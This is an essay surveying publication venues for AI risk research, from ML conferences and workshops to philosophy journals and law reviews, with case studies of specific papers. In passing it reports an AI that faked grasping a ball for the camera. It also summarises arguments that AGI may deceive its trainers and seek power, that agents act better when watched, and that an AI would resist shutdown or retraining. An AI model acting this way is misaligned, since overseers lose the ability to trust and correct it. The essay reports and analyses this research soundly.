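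The paper argues that artificial general intelligence, if trained roughly the way companies train today's models, might learn to deceive the people who reward it. It might also form goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and seek power as a means to them. The paper supports each step with evidence from existing systems where possible. For example, researchers once trained a system to grab a ball with a claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. The later steps are extrapolation, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet.

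Before ICLR accepted the paper, a chair at another venue rejected it as "too speculative", even though the reviewers liked it. This account comes second-hand from an essay by a reader of the paper, but Mindermann commented on a draft and would presumably have corrected a serious mistake. If the account is right, it is an example of what people in the field complain about, that a paper on AI risk can satisfy its reviewers and still be rejected for the kind of argument it makes.

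Ngo, Chan and Mindermann kept revising the paper, posting two new versions in December 2022, one in February 2023 and another on 1 September 2023, four weeks before the 28 September paper deadline given in ICLR's guide for area chairs. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. In the abstract of the published version (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), they call it a position paper and describe its subject as the "technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems". A sceptical reviewer can see immediately from that wording which parts are conjecture.

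The revisions may have won over the second set of reviewers, or the authors may have drawn a more tolerant chair. The paper reached an archival venue about a year and a half after the first preprint, which anyone could read in the meantime. The subject also helped, because a paper on how deep learning might go wrong is still about deep learning, and its authors could cite machine learning experiments at nearly every step. Someone proposing a treaty or a liability rule has far fewer experiments to cite when submitting to ICLR.

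### How many safety papers get in

A 2026 count covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used the papers' titles and abstracts to sort them into four groups: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explanation. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

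It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. There were 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even without that year's NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro found the same steep rise across their ten conferences. The topics are very uneven:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
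| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Eight other topics | 206 | 8.8% |

There are 25 interpretability papers for every paper on policy and governance. Governance and strategy together make up 1.5% of the safety papers, or about one in 1,600 of all the papers the three conferences accepted. The number of papers that address governance is probably higher, because each paper was counted under only one topic. The negligence paper, for example, might well have been counted under monitoring.

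Like Sotala's 2018 list of venues, the count covers only accepted papers. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. If authors submitted about 100 papers on policy and governance over those eight years, 26 acceptances would be normal. If they submitted 500, the acceptance rate was only about 5%. ICLR leaves many rejected submissions online with their reviews, so running the same classifier over those would help estimate how many such papers were submitted there.

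There is some evidence that alignment researchers held back from submitting to mainstream conferences. *What are good alignment conference papers?* (adamShimi, August 2021) describes regular debates about whether alignment researchers should push for more mainstream publication at all. Only one user, Dan H, replied with a list, which named 14 of his own papers, two of them still under review. All 14 were technical, and he put just one under the heading of alignment. Most of the others were about making models robust or detecting unusual inputs. One person's list can't represent the field, but if researchers were still debating whether to submit, some of them presumably didn't.

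Technical safety papers no longer need special treatment. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did (16%), so most of the growth came from machine learning researchers without such links. ICML also requires main-track authors to help with reviewing, so an interpretability paper now has a good chance of reaching someone who works on interpretability. Because so few governance papers get in, this requirement brings in hardly any reviewers who work on governance.

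### Position papers at ICML

The position-paper tracks are the main option for work without a new method or experiment. ICML ran the first of the two in 2024. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) lists the AI and AGI safety community among its suggested topics. Accepted position papers go into the conference proceedings, as main-track papers do.

ICML suggested the regulation of machine learning, including licensing, disclosure and monitoring after release, as one topic for position papers in 2026. A position paper's title must begin with "Position:" and state the position, so the negligence paper would need a new title, perhaps "Position: Companies That Leave Capable AI Agents Unmonitored Are Negligent". The main body must also include a section answering at least one credible opposing view.

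Reviewers of position papers judge whether the paper supports its position well, whether the position matters, and whether it is likely to start a constructive discussion. They also check that the paper says who should do what next. ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree with the position. A position has to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable", which would rule out a paper arguing only that AI should be safe. People who submit position papers don't have to review other submissions in return, which helps a lawyer or philosopher who couldn't competently review most of them.

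Cross-field papers that would not fit easily into a main track built around methods and results have done well under these rules. *Position: Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, from the first year, applies social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, to training a model on feedback from people who disagree. The 2025 papers that ICML chose for talks, listed in dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), include a single-author paper by Ruth Appel on what AI regulation can learn from the regulation of social media, and one arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. In 2026, researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and elsewhere presented a paper arguing that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents.

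### Position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS ran its first position paper track in 2025. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, its chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), reported desk-rejecting 140 of 657 submissions (21%). Some of the rejected papers were badly formatted or hard to follow, or had titles that didn't match their argument. Others were what the chairs called "semi-technical papers", whose authors argued that everyone should adopt their method and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs thought these belonged in the technical track or in a workshop on the method.

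The track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals, or 8%, a third of the main track's rate. NeurIPS (2025) explained in *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* that it deliberately chose few papers so that it could give each one more publicity. Some papers with high scores were passed over, and the low rate is therefore poor evidence that machine learning reviewers dislike position papers. But one reason it gave for passing over good papers was that some required "specialized expertise that might limit broader engagement". This should worry cross-field authors, since a legal argument that only a lawyer can check has that problem.

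The review also went badly. Around 35% of the reviewers didn't respond, so the chairs had to find emergency replacements. Authors filled in a survey instead of replying to their reviewers. Decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines for submitting rejected papers to other conferences.

In *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) promised to fix most of these problems. It planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, let authors and reviewers talk to each other, and bring standards and acceptance rates closer to those in the rest of the conference. If the acceptance rate rose to about a quarter, it would have tripled in a year.

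The 2026 call is also more open to cross-field work than any other at the three conferences. NeurIPS allows "methods from other disciplines and interdisciplinary research without restriction", and authors can name the disciplines they draw on so that the chairs can find suitable reviewers. Papers can be up to nine pages long. Authors have to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in this track, and the chairs may reject it if it clearly fits another one. A section on opposing views is optional, whereas ICML requires one. Claims about machine learning systems still need proper technical support, and NeurIPS warns that arguments must be rigorous however urgent the cause.

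Authors also had to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs, who included the philosopher Seth Lazar, checked this with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the chairs desk-rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 were written by their authors.

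Pangram cut each paper into passages of about 100 words and flagged those that looked machine-written. The chairs rejected a paper outright if at least 90% of its passages were flagged. They also rejected papers with lower scores if there was other evidence, for example if half the passages were flagged and an author had declared no AI use. When the chairs tested Pangram on passages that a model had only copy-edited, it flagged none, but they tested only ten. Pangram's own figures and outside audits put its false alarm rate below 0.1%.

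A model can produce a plausible position paper much more easily than a plausible set of new experiments, so the track will probably continue to have this problem. The chairs expect that authors will routinely have to show how they wrote a paper, so anyone planning to submit one should keep dated drafts.

### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI, one of the two societies that founded AIES, also runs a large general AI conference, which has had a special track on alignment since 2025. The track is archival, and AAAI (2025) published the first year's papers in their own volume of the proceedings. Authors have to choose between this track and the main one when they submit, because AAAI won't transfer papers between them.

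AAAI (2026) set a paper deadline of 21 August 2026 for its next conference, in Montréal in February 2027, and promised decisions by 30 November. The main text can be up to seven pages long. Reviewers consider whether the paper addresses a central problem in making AI safe and aligned, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. They look for a new method or "a new perspective/analysis", which leaves room for conceptual work, but they also judge how well the authors have evaluated their approach. A criterion added this year covers datasets, measurements and tools that others can build on.

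Governance is on the list of topics, but its description has changed. A year earlier, AAAI (2025) asked how to put in place "policies and regulations" for developing and deploying AI models. The latest call covers how to manage AI development collectively and what "technical analysis and tooling" would support governance, such as audits and incident reporting. It also replaces the topic of superintelligence with AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research. Both changes favour papers that measure or build something. The negligence paper could still go there if it led with the monitor's catch rate and kept the legal discussion short, but a purely legal paper would be risky to submit.

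The track probably appeals to AI risk authors mainly because of its reviewers. Scalable oversight and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) are official keywords here, while a main-track reviewer may never have heard of either. Authors can use the seven pages for their argument instead of explaining why the topic matters.

### How workshops work

Several months before a conference, each group of researchers that wants to run a workshop sends the conference's workshop chairs a proposal with a description of the topic, a list of likely speakers and a plan for reviewing papers. The chairs accept some of the proposals, and the organisers of each accepted workshop then publish their own call for papers, usually with a deadline after the main conference has closed to submissions. They also recruit their own reviewers, often from among their colleagues and the people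 submitting.

Workshop papers are often shorter than main-track papers, and their reviews are shorter too. Reviewers mostly ask whether a paper is on topic, free of obvious errors and interesting enough to discuss. There is usually no rebuttal, and organisers can be lenient because an extra poster takes up little space. Reviewers will catch a paper that makes no sense, but they are unlikely to catch a subtle mistake in a proof or a legal argument.

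At a workshop, a few authors give short talks and the rest present posters. The programme for one ICML alignment workshop in 2025 allotted 15 minutes to each of these talks, between longer invited lectures. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, gave one of the lectures, on what AI alignment can learn from how human societies align their members. Invited speakers don't go through peer review, so a workshop can bring in another discipline much faster than a main track can.

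Most workshops are deliberately non-archival. The organisers post accepted papers on a website but don't include them in the conference proceedings. Researchers can therefore present unfinished work, get feedback, and still submit a fuller version to a main track or a journal. If workshops were archival, researchers would submit their best work elsewhere.

Workshops give authors an audience that has chosen the topic, feedback within weeks, and the chance to meet future co-authors and employers. Acceptance doesn't do much to certify the quality of a paper, and a hiring committee will distinguish workshop papers from main-track ones. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, did the same when it announced that its members had 88 papers at ICML 2026, listing the 72 main-track papers and the 16 workshop papers separately.

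### Safety workshops, and where their papers went

Several workshops have focused on safety. Two of them, SafeAI (held alongside the AAAI conference) and AISafety (held alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, or IJCAI), are partial exceptions to the rule that workshop papers are non-archival. Both published papers in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series, which made the papers stable and citable.

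The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 accepted technical work on robustness, monitoring and alignment. It also offered prizes for the best analyses of how a paper's results related to the risks of advanced AI. Few main-track reviewers would have given credit for such analysis. The workshop on Technical AI Governance at ICML in 2025 covered tools and technical analysis that help people govern AI. Of the workshops here, it would have suited the negligence paper best.

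Some workshop papers are later published at an archival venue. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues presented a NeurIPS workshop paper on how to beat a professional-level Go program with moves that would fail against a decent amateur. After further work they changed "professional-level" to "superhuman" in the title, and ICML published the paper in 2023.

Some workshop papers lead to a different paper at a main conference. At the AISafety workshop in 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind presented a way of penalising an AI agent for side effects that its designers didn't want. In 2020, Krakovna, several of the same colleagues and Ngo published a new method for the same problem in the NeurIPS main track.

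Some strong workshop papers never move on to a conference or journal. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro won a best-paper award at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop for an early study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. Their paper became a standard reference on the subject, but it remained a workshop paper and a preprint. A study by Javier Rando and colleagues, presented at the same workshop, showed how to get around the safety filter of an image generator and had a similar history.

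These four papers are well known and all technical, so they don't show how often a typical workshop paper is later published elsewhere. The next step is also less clear for a governance paper. Wang and colleagues could strengthen their experiments and submit the result to ICML's main track, while a workshop paper on liability could go to the position-paper tracks, AIES, or a journal in another discipline.

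## Philosophy journals

A paper on AI risk that is mostly argument may do better at a philosophy journal than at a machine learning conference. Philosophers don't expect experiments, and an article can run to 20 or 30 pages, compared with nine at a conference. But the best-known journals take months to decide, and they reject nearly all submissions.

### From submission to decision

The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most selective in the field, takes papers of up to 12,000 words and publishes about thirty a year. Its review is triple-anonymous, which normally means that referees and deciding editors don't know who wrote a paper, and authors don't know who the referees are. Authors have to disguise references to their own work, and the editors may reject a paper that reveals its author. Anonymity is weaker for a paper already on arXiv, since any referee can search for the title.

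Philosophers send a paper to one journal at a time. The Journal of Philosophy refuses simultaneous submissions, and it won't reconsider a rejected paper, even a heavily revised one, unless the editors ask. Journals rarely accept a paper outright, so the best likely verdict is "revise and resubmit", which means the editors want changes and will reconsider the paper without promising to accept it. On the APA Journal Surveys page for *Philosophical Studies*, where authors report what happened to their submissions, only 46 of 743 first verdicts (6%) were acceptances. Of the 131 revised papers, the journal accepted 106 (81%). Respondents aren't a random sample, but an invitation to revise clearly makes acceptance much more likely.

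The Journal of Philosophy received 403 papers in the first half of 2025, and its editors desk-rejected 192 of them, nearly half. That figure is more informative than the one Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) drew attention to, which is that the journal had accepted one of the 403 by 1 July. The acceptance figure is misleading because a paper that needs a round of revision can hardly get through in six months. The managing editor replied that the journal had accepted about 25 papers so far that year, most of them submitted in 2024.

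Other journals are less selective. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) accepts one paper in ten. PJIP (2024), a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals. *Ethics* had the lowest rate, at 1.5%.

| Journal | Acceptance rate | Days to rejection without reports | Days to rejection or decision with reports |
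|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Philosophy (March–May 2024) | 1.6% | 47 | 127 |
| BJPS (2024) | 10% | 13 | 71 |
| PJIP averages (mostly 2023) | 21.1% | 14 | 95 |

At the average speed, three rejections in a row after full review take more than nine months. Journals also sometimes close to submissions. The Journal of Philosophy stopped taking new papers on 16 January 2026 to clear a backlog of accepted papers, and expected to reopen on 17 August.

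Much of the delay in review comes from the search for referees. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) sent 1,471 invitations in 2024, an average of six per paper, and referees accepted 598 of them. A cross-field paper probably takes longer, because few philosophers can judge its technical content. A team of authors from different fields would not look unusual, since co-authored papers made up 24% of BJPS submissions that year and 32% of acceptances.

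### Generalist journals

*Philosophical Studies*, *Synthese* and *Noûs* publish work from most areas of philosophy. Of the three, *Philosophical Studies* seems to have published by far the most papers on AI risk.

One of its papers, *AI safety* (2025), argues that safety measures may do more harm than good in expectation if they let AI systems grow more powerful before failing, because the eventual failure will be worse. It examines three ways of resisting this conclusion and finds difficulties with each. *What Is AI Safety?*, published in the same journal in June 2025, argues that every effort to prevent harm from AI should count as safety work, including work on bias and privacy. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, lists a paper by Christian Tarsney as forthcoming in the journal, on why AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people do. A philosopher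 can assess all three papers without running experiments.

*Philosophical Studies* has also devoted special issues to AI. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks edited one on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini is a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The center advertised the call for papers, with a deadline of 1 November 2023, on its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page. Kirk-Giannini was one of the fellows, and the center lists the issue among his fellowship work.

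Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk, paid for the fellowship. Its recommended grant of $1,433,000 also covered a workshop on robustness and some competition prizes. The grant description doesn't include the special issue, so the foundation may have paid for it only indirectly, by supporting one of its editors.

AI risk papers also reached journals through special issues in the early 2010s, when sympathetic guest editors invited the work. Unlike those journals, *Philosophical Studies* is a leading generalist journal. Besides its special issue on AI safety, it had a separate one on AI and moral and political theory. *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* (Lazar 2024) announced eight papers from that issue. Special issues are useful to authors because the editors want papers on the topic and know who could referee them.

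According to PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project*, authors who submitted between 2019 and 2023 waited an average of 2.6 months for a response from *Noûs*, 3.5 from *Synthese* and 3.7 from *Philosophical Studies*. *Synthese* gave comments to 99% of these authors, *Philosophical Studies* to 63% and *Noûs* to 37%. Someone writing outside their own discipline may care more about getting comments than about waiting an extra month.

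### Technology journals

*Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology*, *Philosophy & Technology* and *AI & Society* specialise in computing and its effects, so authors don't have to persuade editors that AI is a suitable subject. *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's paper on the goals of superintelligent agents in 2012. *AI & Society* published a paper by Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini arguing that language agents (AI agents built around a language model) reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. *Philosophy & Technology* published Kirk-Giannini's "Is Alignment Unsafe?", which is four pages long.

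The second of these papers depends on facts about language agents. Referees at the technology journals are more likely to know what a language agent is and to tolerate a few pages on how one works, which is probably the main advantage of these journals for cross-field work.

Surveys of the field suit *Philosophy Compass*, which specialises in expository papers, but not the *Journal of Philosophy*, which doesn't take them. *Philosophy Compass* published "Artificial Intelligence" (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2025), on the main technical approaches to safety. Among newer journals, *Philosophy of AI* is free for authors and readers (Löhr, "Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of 'Philosophy of AI'"), and the *Alignment Journal*, founded in 2026, is open to moral philosophy and decision theory.

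### One decision theory, two papers

Two papers from MIRI defend the same theory and share an author, but one appeared in the Journal of Philosophy and the other remained a preprint. Comparing them is close to a natural experiment on what philosophy journals reject.

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose. In its most famous puzzle, Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

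Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. It recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can't change what is already in them and taking both always gains an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It recommends taking one box, because people who take one leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000.

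*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule, under which an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has in effect already computed the same function. The function's output therefore determines both the prediction and the choice, so the agent should take one box.

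*Cheating Death in Damascus* came from material cut from a much longer early draft of another paper, according to MIRI's *New paper*. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it at a philosophy workshop in Seattle. MIRI announced its acceptance in the *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), and the journal printed it in May 2020, three years after the workshop (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

### What the referee objected to

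Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the first paper for a journal he doesn't name. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his main objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, although referees don't usually do this.

He thought the paper was unclear about which question its agent should ask. In some passages she asks what would happen if she performed an act, and in others what would happen if functional decision theory recommended it. The answers can differ. Suppose a blackmailer is good at predicting who would pay and threatens only those people. If someone who has already received the threat refused, her secret would come out. But if the theory recommended refusing, she would probably never have received the threat.

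Schwarz's second worry was about logic. The function has only one output for any given input, so supposing that it had a different one means supposing something mathematically false. In standard logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for this kind of reasoning, but Schwarz wanted them to explain much more about how it was supposed to work.

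Schwarz also objected to the repeated claim that agents who follow the theory "outperform" others. They are less likely to be blackmailed, but someone who has already received the blackmail letter does better by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares restricted their claim to "fair" problems, but Schwarz saw no definition of fairness that a supporter of a rival theory would have to accept. He found their criticisms of rival theories mostly unoriginal or mistaken, and complained that they hadn't discussed similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. The arXiv version mentions Gauthier once, in a list, and doesn't cite Fisher.

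Schwarz thinks the theory gives "insane" advice about blackmail. But he says his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, since published papers rarely convince him either.

### What the accepted paper did differently

The anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts less weight on Newcomb's problem, because philosophers disagree about the right answer. It relies instead on cases where the authors expected most readers to agree. In one, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells you that he will come for you tomorrow. He has already predicted which of two cities you will be in, and he is never wrong, except that he can't predict a truly random coin toss. You value your life at $1,000 and can buy a truly random coin for $1.

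You will certainly die if you choose a city yourself, but you have a 50% chance of surviving if you let the coin choose. A causal decision theorist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values going to either one at $500. She values the coin at only $499, because she thinks it offers the same chance of survival but costs $1. She therefore chooses a city herself and dies.

The manuscript also challenges the best existing defences of causal decision theory. It examines James Joyce's version, in which an agent keeps revising her beliefs about what she will do until they settle, and argues that this doesn't help. Schwarz had complained that the other paper ignored almost all the detailed versions of the theory. The manuscript's abstract includes the caveat that a full account will need a theory of reasoning from logical impossibilities. The published abstract refers to "counterexamples"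 to the rival theories, rather than the earlier "fatal counterexamples".

The manuscript doesn't mention AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their conclusion that AI systems will often face opponents who can predict them.

### Subject, argument or presentation?

The subject alone can't have been the reason for the rejection, since one of the most selective philosophy journals published a defence of the same theory. AI probably wasn't the problem either, because it plays only a small part in the rejected paper and Schwarz's published objections don't discuss it.

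The argument itself is harder to rule out as an explanation. Schwarz blamed mainly the presentation, and denied that the authors' position outside academia mattered. But several of his objections, such as the one about logical impossibility, concern the substance. The accepted paper had the same gap, and its manuscript also names Gauthier only in passing and leaves out Fisher. But it admitted the gap and chose examples that didn't depend on filling it. Levinstein and Soares probably succeeded because they claimed less and defended it better against the existing literature, which is partly presentation and partly argument.

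Luck may have mattered as well. The papers had different referees and perhaps went to different journals, and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, knew what such referees expect. Schwarz put acceptance rates at highly ranked journals below 5%, so a single rejection hardly needs a special explanation. He thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. People still read it despite the rejection. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* mainly criticizes the arXiv paper, although its author had also read a version of the other paper.

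However, both papers belong to a single discipline. They show that ideas from an AI risk organisation can get into a top philosophy journal, but they don't show how a journal would treat a paper that also relied on experiments or law.

### What to keep and what to cut

Philosophy journals usually accept a cross-field paper only after it has been cut down to its argument. The hypothetical negligence paper would need a different main argument. Its calculation assumes that a monitor's value is equal to the value of what it catches, and a philosopher could write a whole article about why that is wrong.

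Suppose an agent behaves better when it believes it is being watched. A monitor deters 80% of the dangerous actions the agent would otherwise have taken and catches half of the rest. Its catch rate is only 50%, but it prevents 90% of the harm. If the expected loss without the monitor is $5 million a year, the monitor saves $4.5 million, not the $2.5 million implied by its catch rate. Assessing negligence requires knowing what the agent would have done without the monitor, and nobody can determine that from a log of caught actions.

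The paper would keep that argument, the formula and one numerical example. Referees would probably want more moral philosophy, starting with why a comparison of total costs should settle the matter when the company saves the price of the monitor and strangers bear the risk. The author would reduce the experiment to a sentence and a reference to a preprint, and cut the test cases, the comparison of different monitors, most of the case law and any detailed proposal for what regulators should require. A technology journal might let the author keep a page or two on how monitors work.

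## Law reviews and policy journals

Law reviews are the main journals of legal scholarship in the United States, and several have accepted long articles on AI risk in the past few years. Outsiders find them strange because law students run them. In a law review, the negligence paper would have 80 pages for the case law and regulatory proposals that a philosophy journal's editors would want cut.

### How students choose articles

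At the most prestigious outlets, the Harvard Law Review and the Yale Law Journal, students pick and edit the articles. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, described this system in the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025). He believed that the Harvard editors, perhaps 60 of them, make the final choice by discussion and vote.

Authors send the same manuscript to many law reviews at once. Most do it through Scholastica, a website that handles submissions for over 80% of the top general law reviews, according to its *Law Review Author Guide*. Scholastica reports that submissions peak in February and March and again in August and September. Some journals open only once a year. The Northwestern University Law Review takes open submissions from early February to early March and does not review submissions in the summer.

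An author who receives an offer from a lower-ranked journal can take that offer to higher-ranked journals that still have the manuscript and ask them to decide before its deadline. If one of them makes an offer, she can repeat the process with journals ranked higher still. Scholastica tells authors to send these "expedite" requests only when they have an actual offer.

The system suits professors who want a prestigious placement, as Cicchini argues in *Law Review Publishing*, but it burdens the editors of lower-ranked journals, who do much of the first reading. Some professors even submit to journals whose offers they would never accept, just to use those offers to request faster review elsewhere. Cicchini suggests that journals hold offers open for only eight hours. Some journals have set up exclusive tracks, in which an author submits to one journal alone, usually for one to three weeks,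 in exchange for an earlier reading.

The William & Mary Law Review receives about 1,800 submissions a year for six issues, according to its *Submissions* page. If each issue carries five articles, the editors accept fewer than 2%, which is close to the rate at the Journal of Philosophy. An author's chance of an offer from at least one law review is much higher, because she can submit to many at once. With a 2% chance at each of 50 journals, she would have a 64% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. They aren't, since an article that fails to interest one group of student editors will probably fail to interest others, but she can get all the decisions in one season instead of one after another over several years.

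### What student editors can check

Law review articles are very long. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) runs to about 90 pages, and its seven-page introduction alone has 44 footnotes. Student editors look up the sources and check that the cited page supports the sentence. This check is more thorough than machine learning conferences normally provide, but a source can support the sentence and still be wrong or irrelevant.

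The editors handling the negligence paper would know the Hand formula from their first year of law school. They would find the preprint with the experiment and confirm that it reports a 90% catch rate, but they would have no particular reason to ask whether that rate would hold in real use.

Salib and Goldstein's introduction has two small flaws that a machine learning referee would probably have caught, though neither affects the article's argument. First, they report that thousands of top AI researchers put the odds of humans losing control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similar, at about 19%. That figure is the mean answer in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median was 10%, so the typical respondent was much less worried. Second, they describe the people surveyed as published in their field's "top journals", but most of the top venues in AI are conferences.

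Legal scholars get much of their specialist criticism before they submit, from colleagues and at workshops, and the first footnote lists who helped. Salib and Goldstein presented their paper at two law schools, the Center for AI Safety and two Oxford institutes. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) thank several people from AI safety, including Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. Such a footnote shows that competent people saw a draft, but not what they objected to or whether the authors took any notice.

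Dodson and Hirsch (2018), a law journal's faculty adviser and a student who had just helped run it, concluded that student-edited journals have some merits but remain "deeply flawed". Salib told Filan that he was "weakly in favor" of them. His co-author, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, publishes under peer review and complains that it makes people write for the handful of specialists likely to referee their papers. Unfashionable arguments then have little chance, because everyone qualified to judge them already disagrees. At a law review, several dozen clever generalists argue about the paper, and there are many more good journals to try.

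The case for student editors is stronger than usual for cross-field papers, because a referee from one field can judge only part of such a paper. Student editors have an equally modest understanding of both halves and can see how they fit together. But they are also more likely to accept a paper whose technical half is wrong.

### Weil on tort law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had mostly worked on environmental law, spent the summer of 2023 on a fellowship that brought social scientists and philosophers into AI safety. He was the only lawyer in the group, and his mentor was an AI researcher, Alan Chan. Weil's article came out of that work. His February 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes an 80-page draft that took about six months.

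Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that the threat of a tort suit (a lawsuit over a civil wrong) gives AI companies too little reason to be careful, because most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters so large that no company could pay for the damage and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been part of something much worse.

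Suppose a company ran a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, and under Weil's scheme the company would pay for it through damages in the smaller cases that do reach court. To set the damages in each case, a court would need to know how large a risk the company should have seen when it trained or released the system, and how closely the harm in court is tied to the catastrophe. If the measures that would have prevented that harm would also have made the catastrophe much less likely, the damages should be higher.

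Lawyers can't estimate either number on their own. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil asked technical researchers to help. He had already explained the formula to them in a separate forum post, evidently because he didn't expect them to find it in a law review. There are legal problems too. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement without legislation. He also points out that current American law, taken literally, would value a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because in almost every state only survivors can claim for a death itself, and extinction would leave none.

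According to a footnote in Salib and Goldstein, the article is now called "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" and will appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

### Salib and Goldstein on AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should let artificial general intelligences make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system is now the property of the company that built it. The company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system will want to prevent that. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked.

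Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it if it already expects to be switched off. A peace treaty would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it after a serious breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each trade makes both sides a little better off, and an attack would end all future trade. If a year's trade is worth 1 to the AI, and it values each following year at 95% of the one before, trading indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so an attack makes sense only if the AI expects to gain more than 20 from it.

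A game theorist would ask what happens if the AI knows when trade will end. It might then attack in the last round. Humans would foresee this and attack in the round before, and the same reasoning could run back to the start. Salib accepts that the initial prisoner's dilemma doesn't arise if the AI is so powerful that it has little to fear from a war with humans.

The published article kept nearly all of this. It has payoff models, a formal appendix and a section on whether human labour will still be worth buying. Salib said that game theory tables are unusual in a law review, and that even in law and economics only a small minority of scholars use them.

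The draft was on SSRN, a preprint server, by 3 August 2024, when Matthew Barnett (2024) linked to it in a forum post of the same name. The Virginia Law Review had accepted it by June 2025 and printed it in June 2026. The authors updated it between acceptance and printing. The printed text mentions an AI model released in February 2026, and some footnotes cite web pages last checked in April 2026.

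Salib's account of writing the article helps explain why some AI risk research never reached an editor. He had the idea around the time he was looking for an academic job, when, he said, nobody could apply to law schools as a scholar of law and AI. Colleagues asked whether AI risk wasn't science fiction. He mostly set the idea aside until he had a conventional record for tenure, and even in 2024 he thought the paper might not find a publisher, but one of the better law reviews in the country took it. His pessimism may have been justified a few years earlier, since he also noticed legal audiences changing quickly. Law faculties had mostly resisted the premises of an earlier paper he presented, but a faculty workshop at Fordham Law School went straight to arguing about the payoffs in this one.

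### O'Keefe and colleagues on law-following AI

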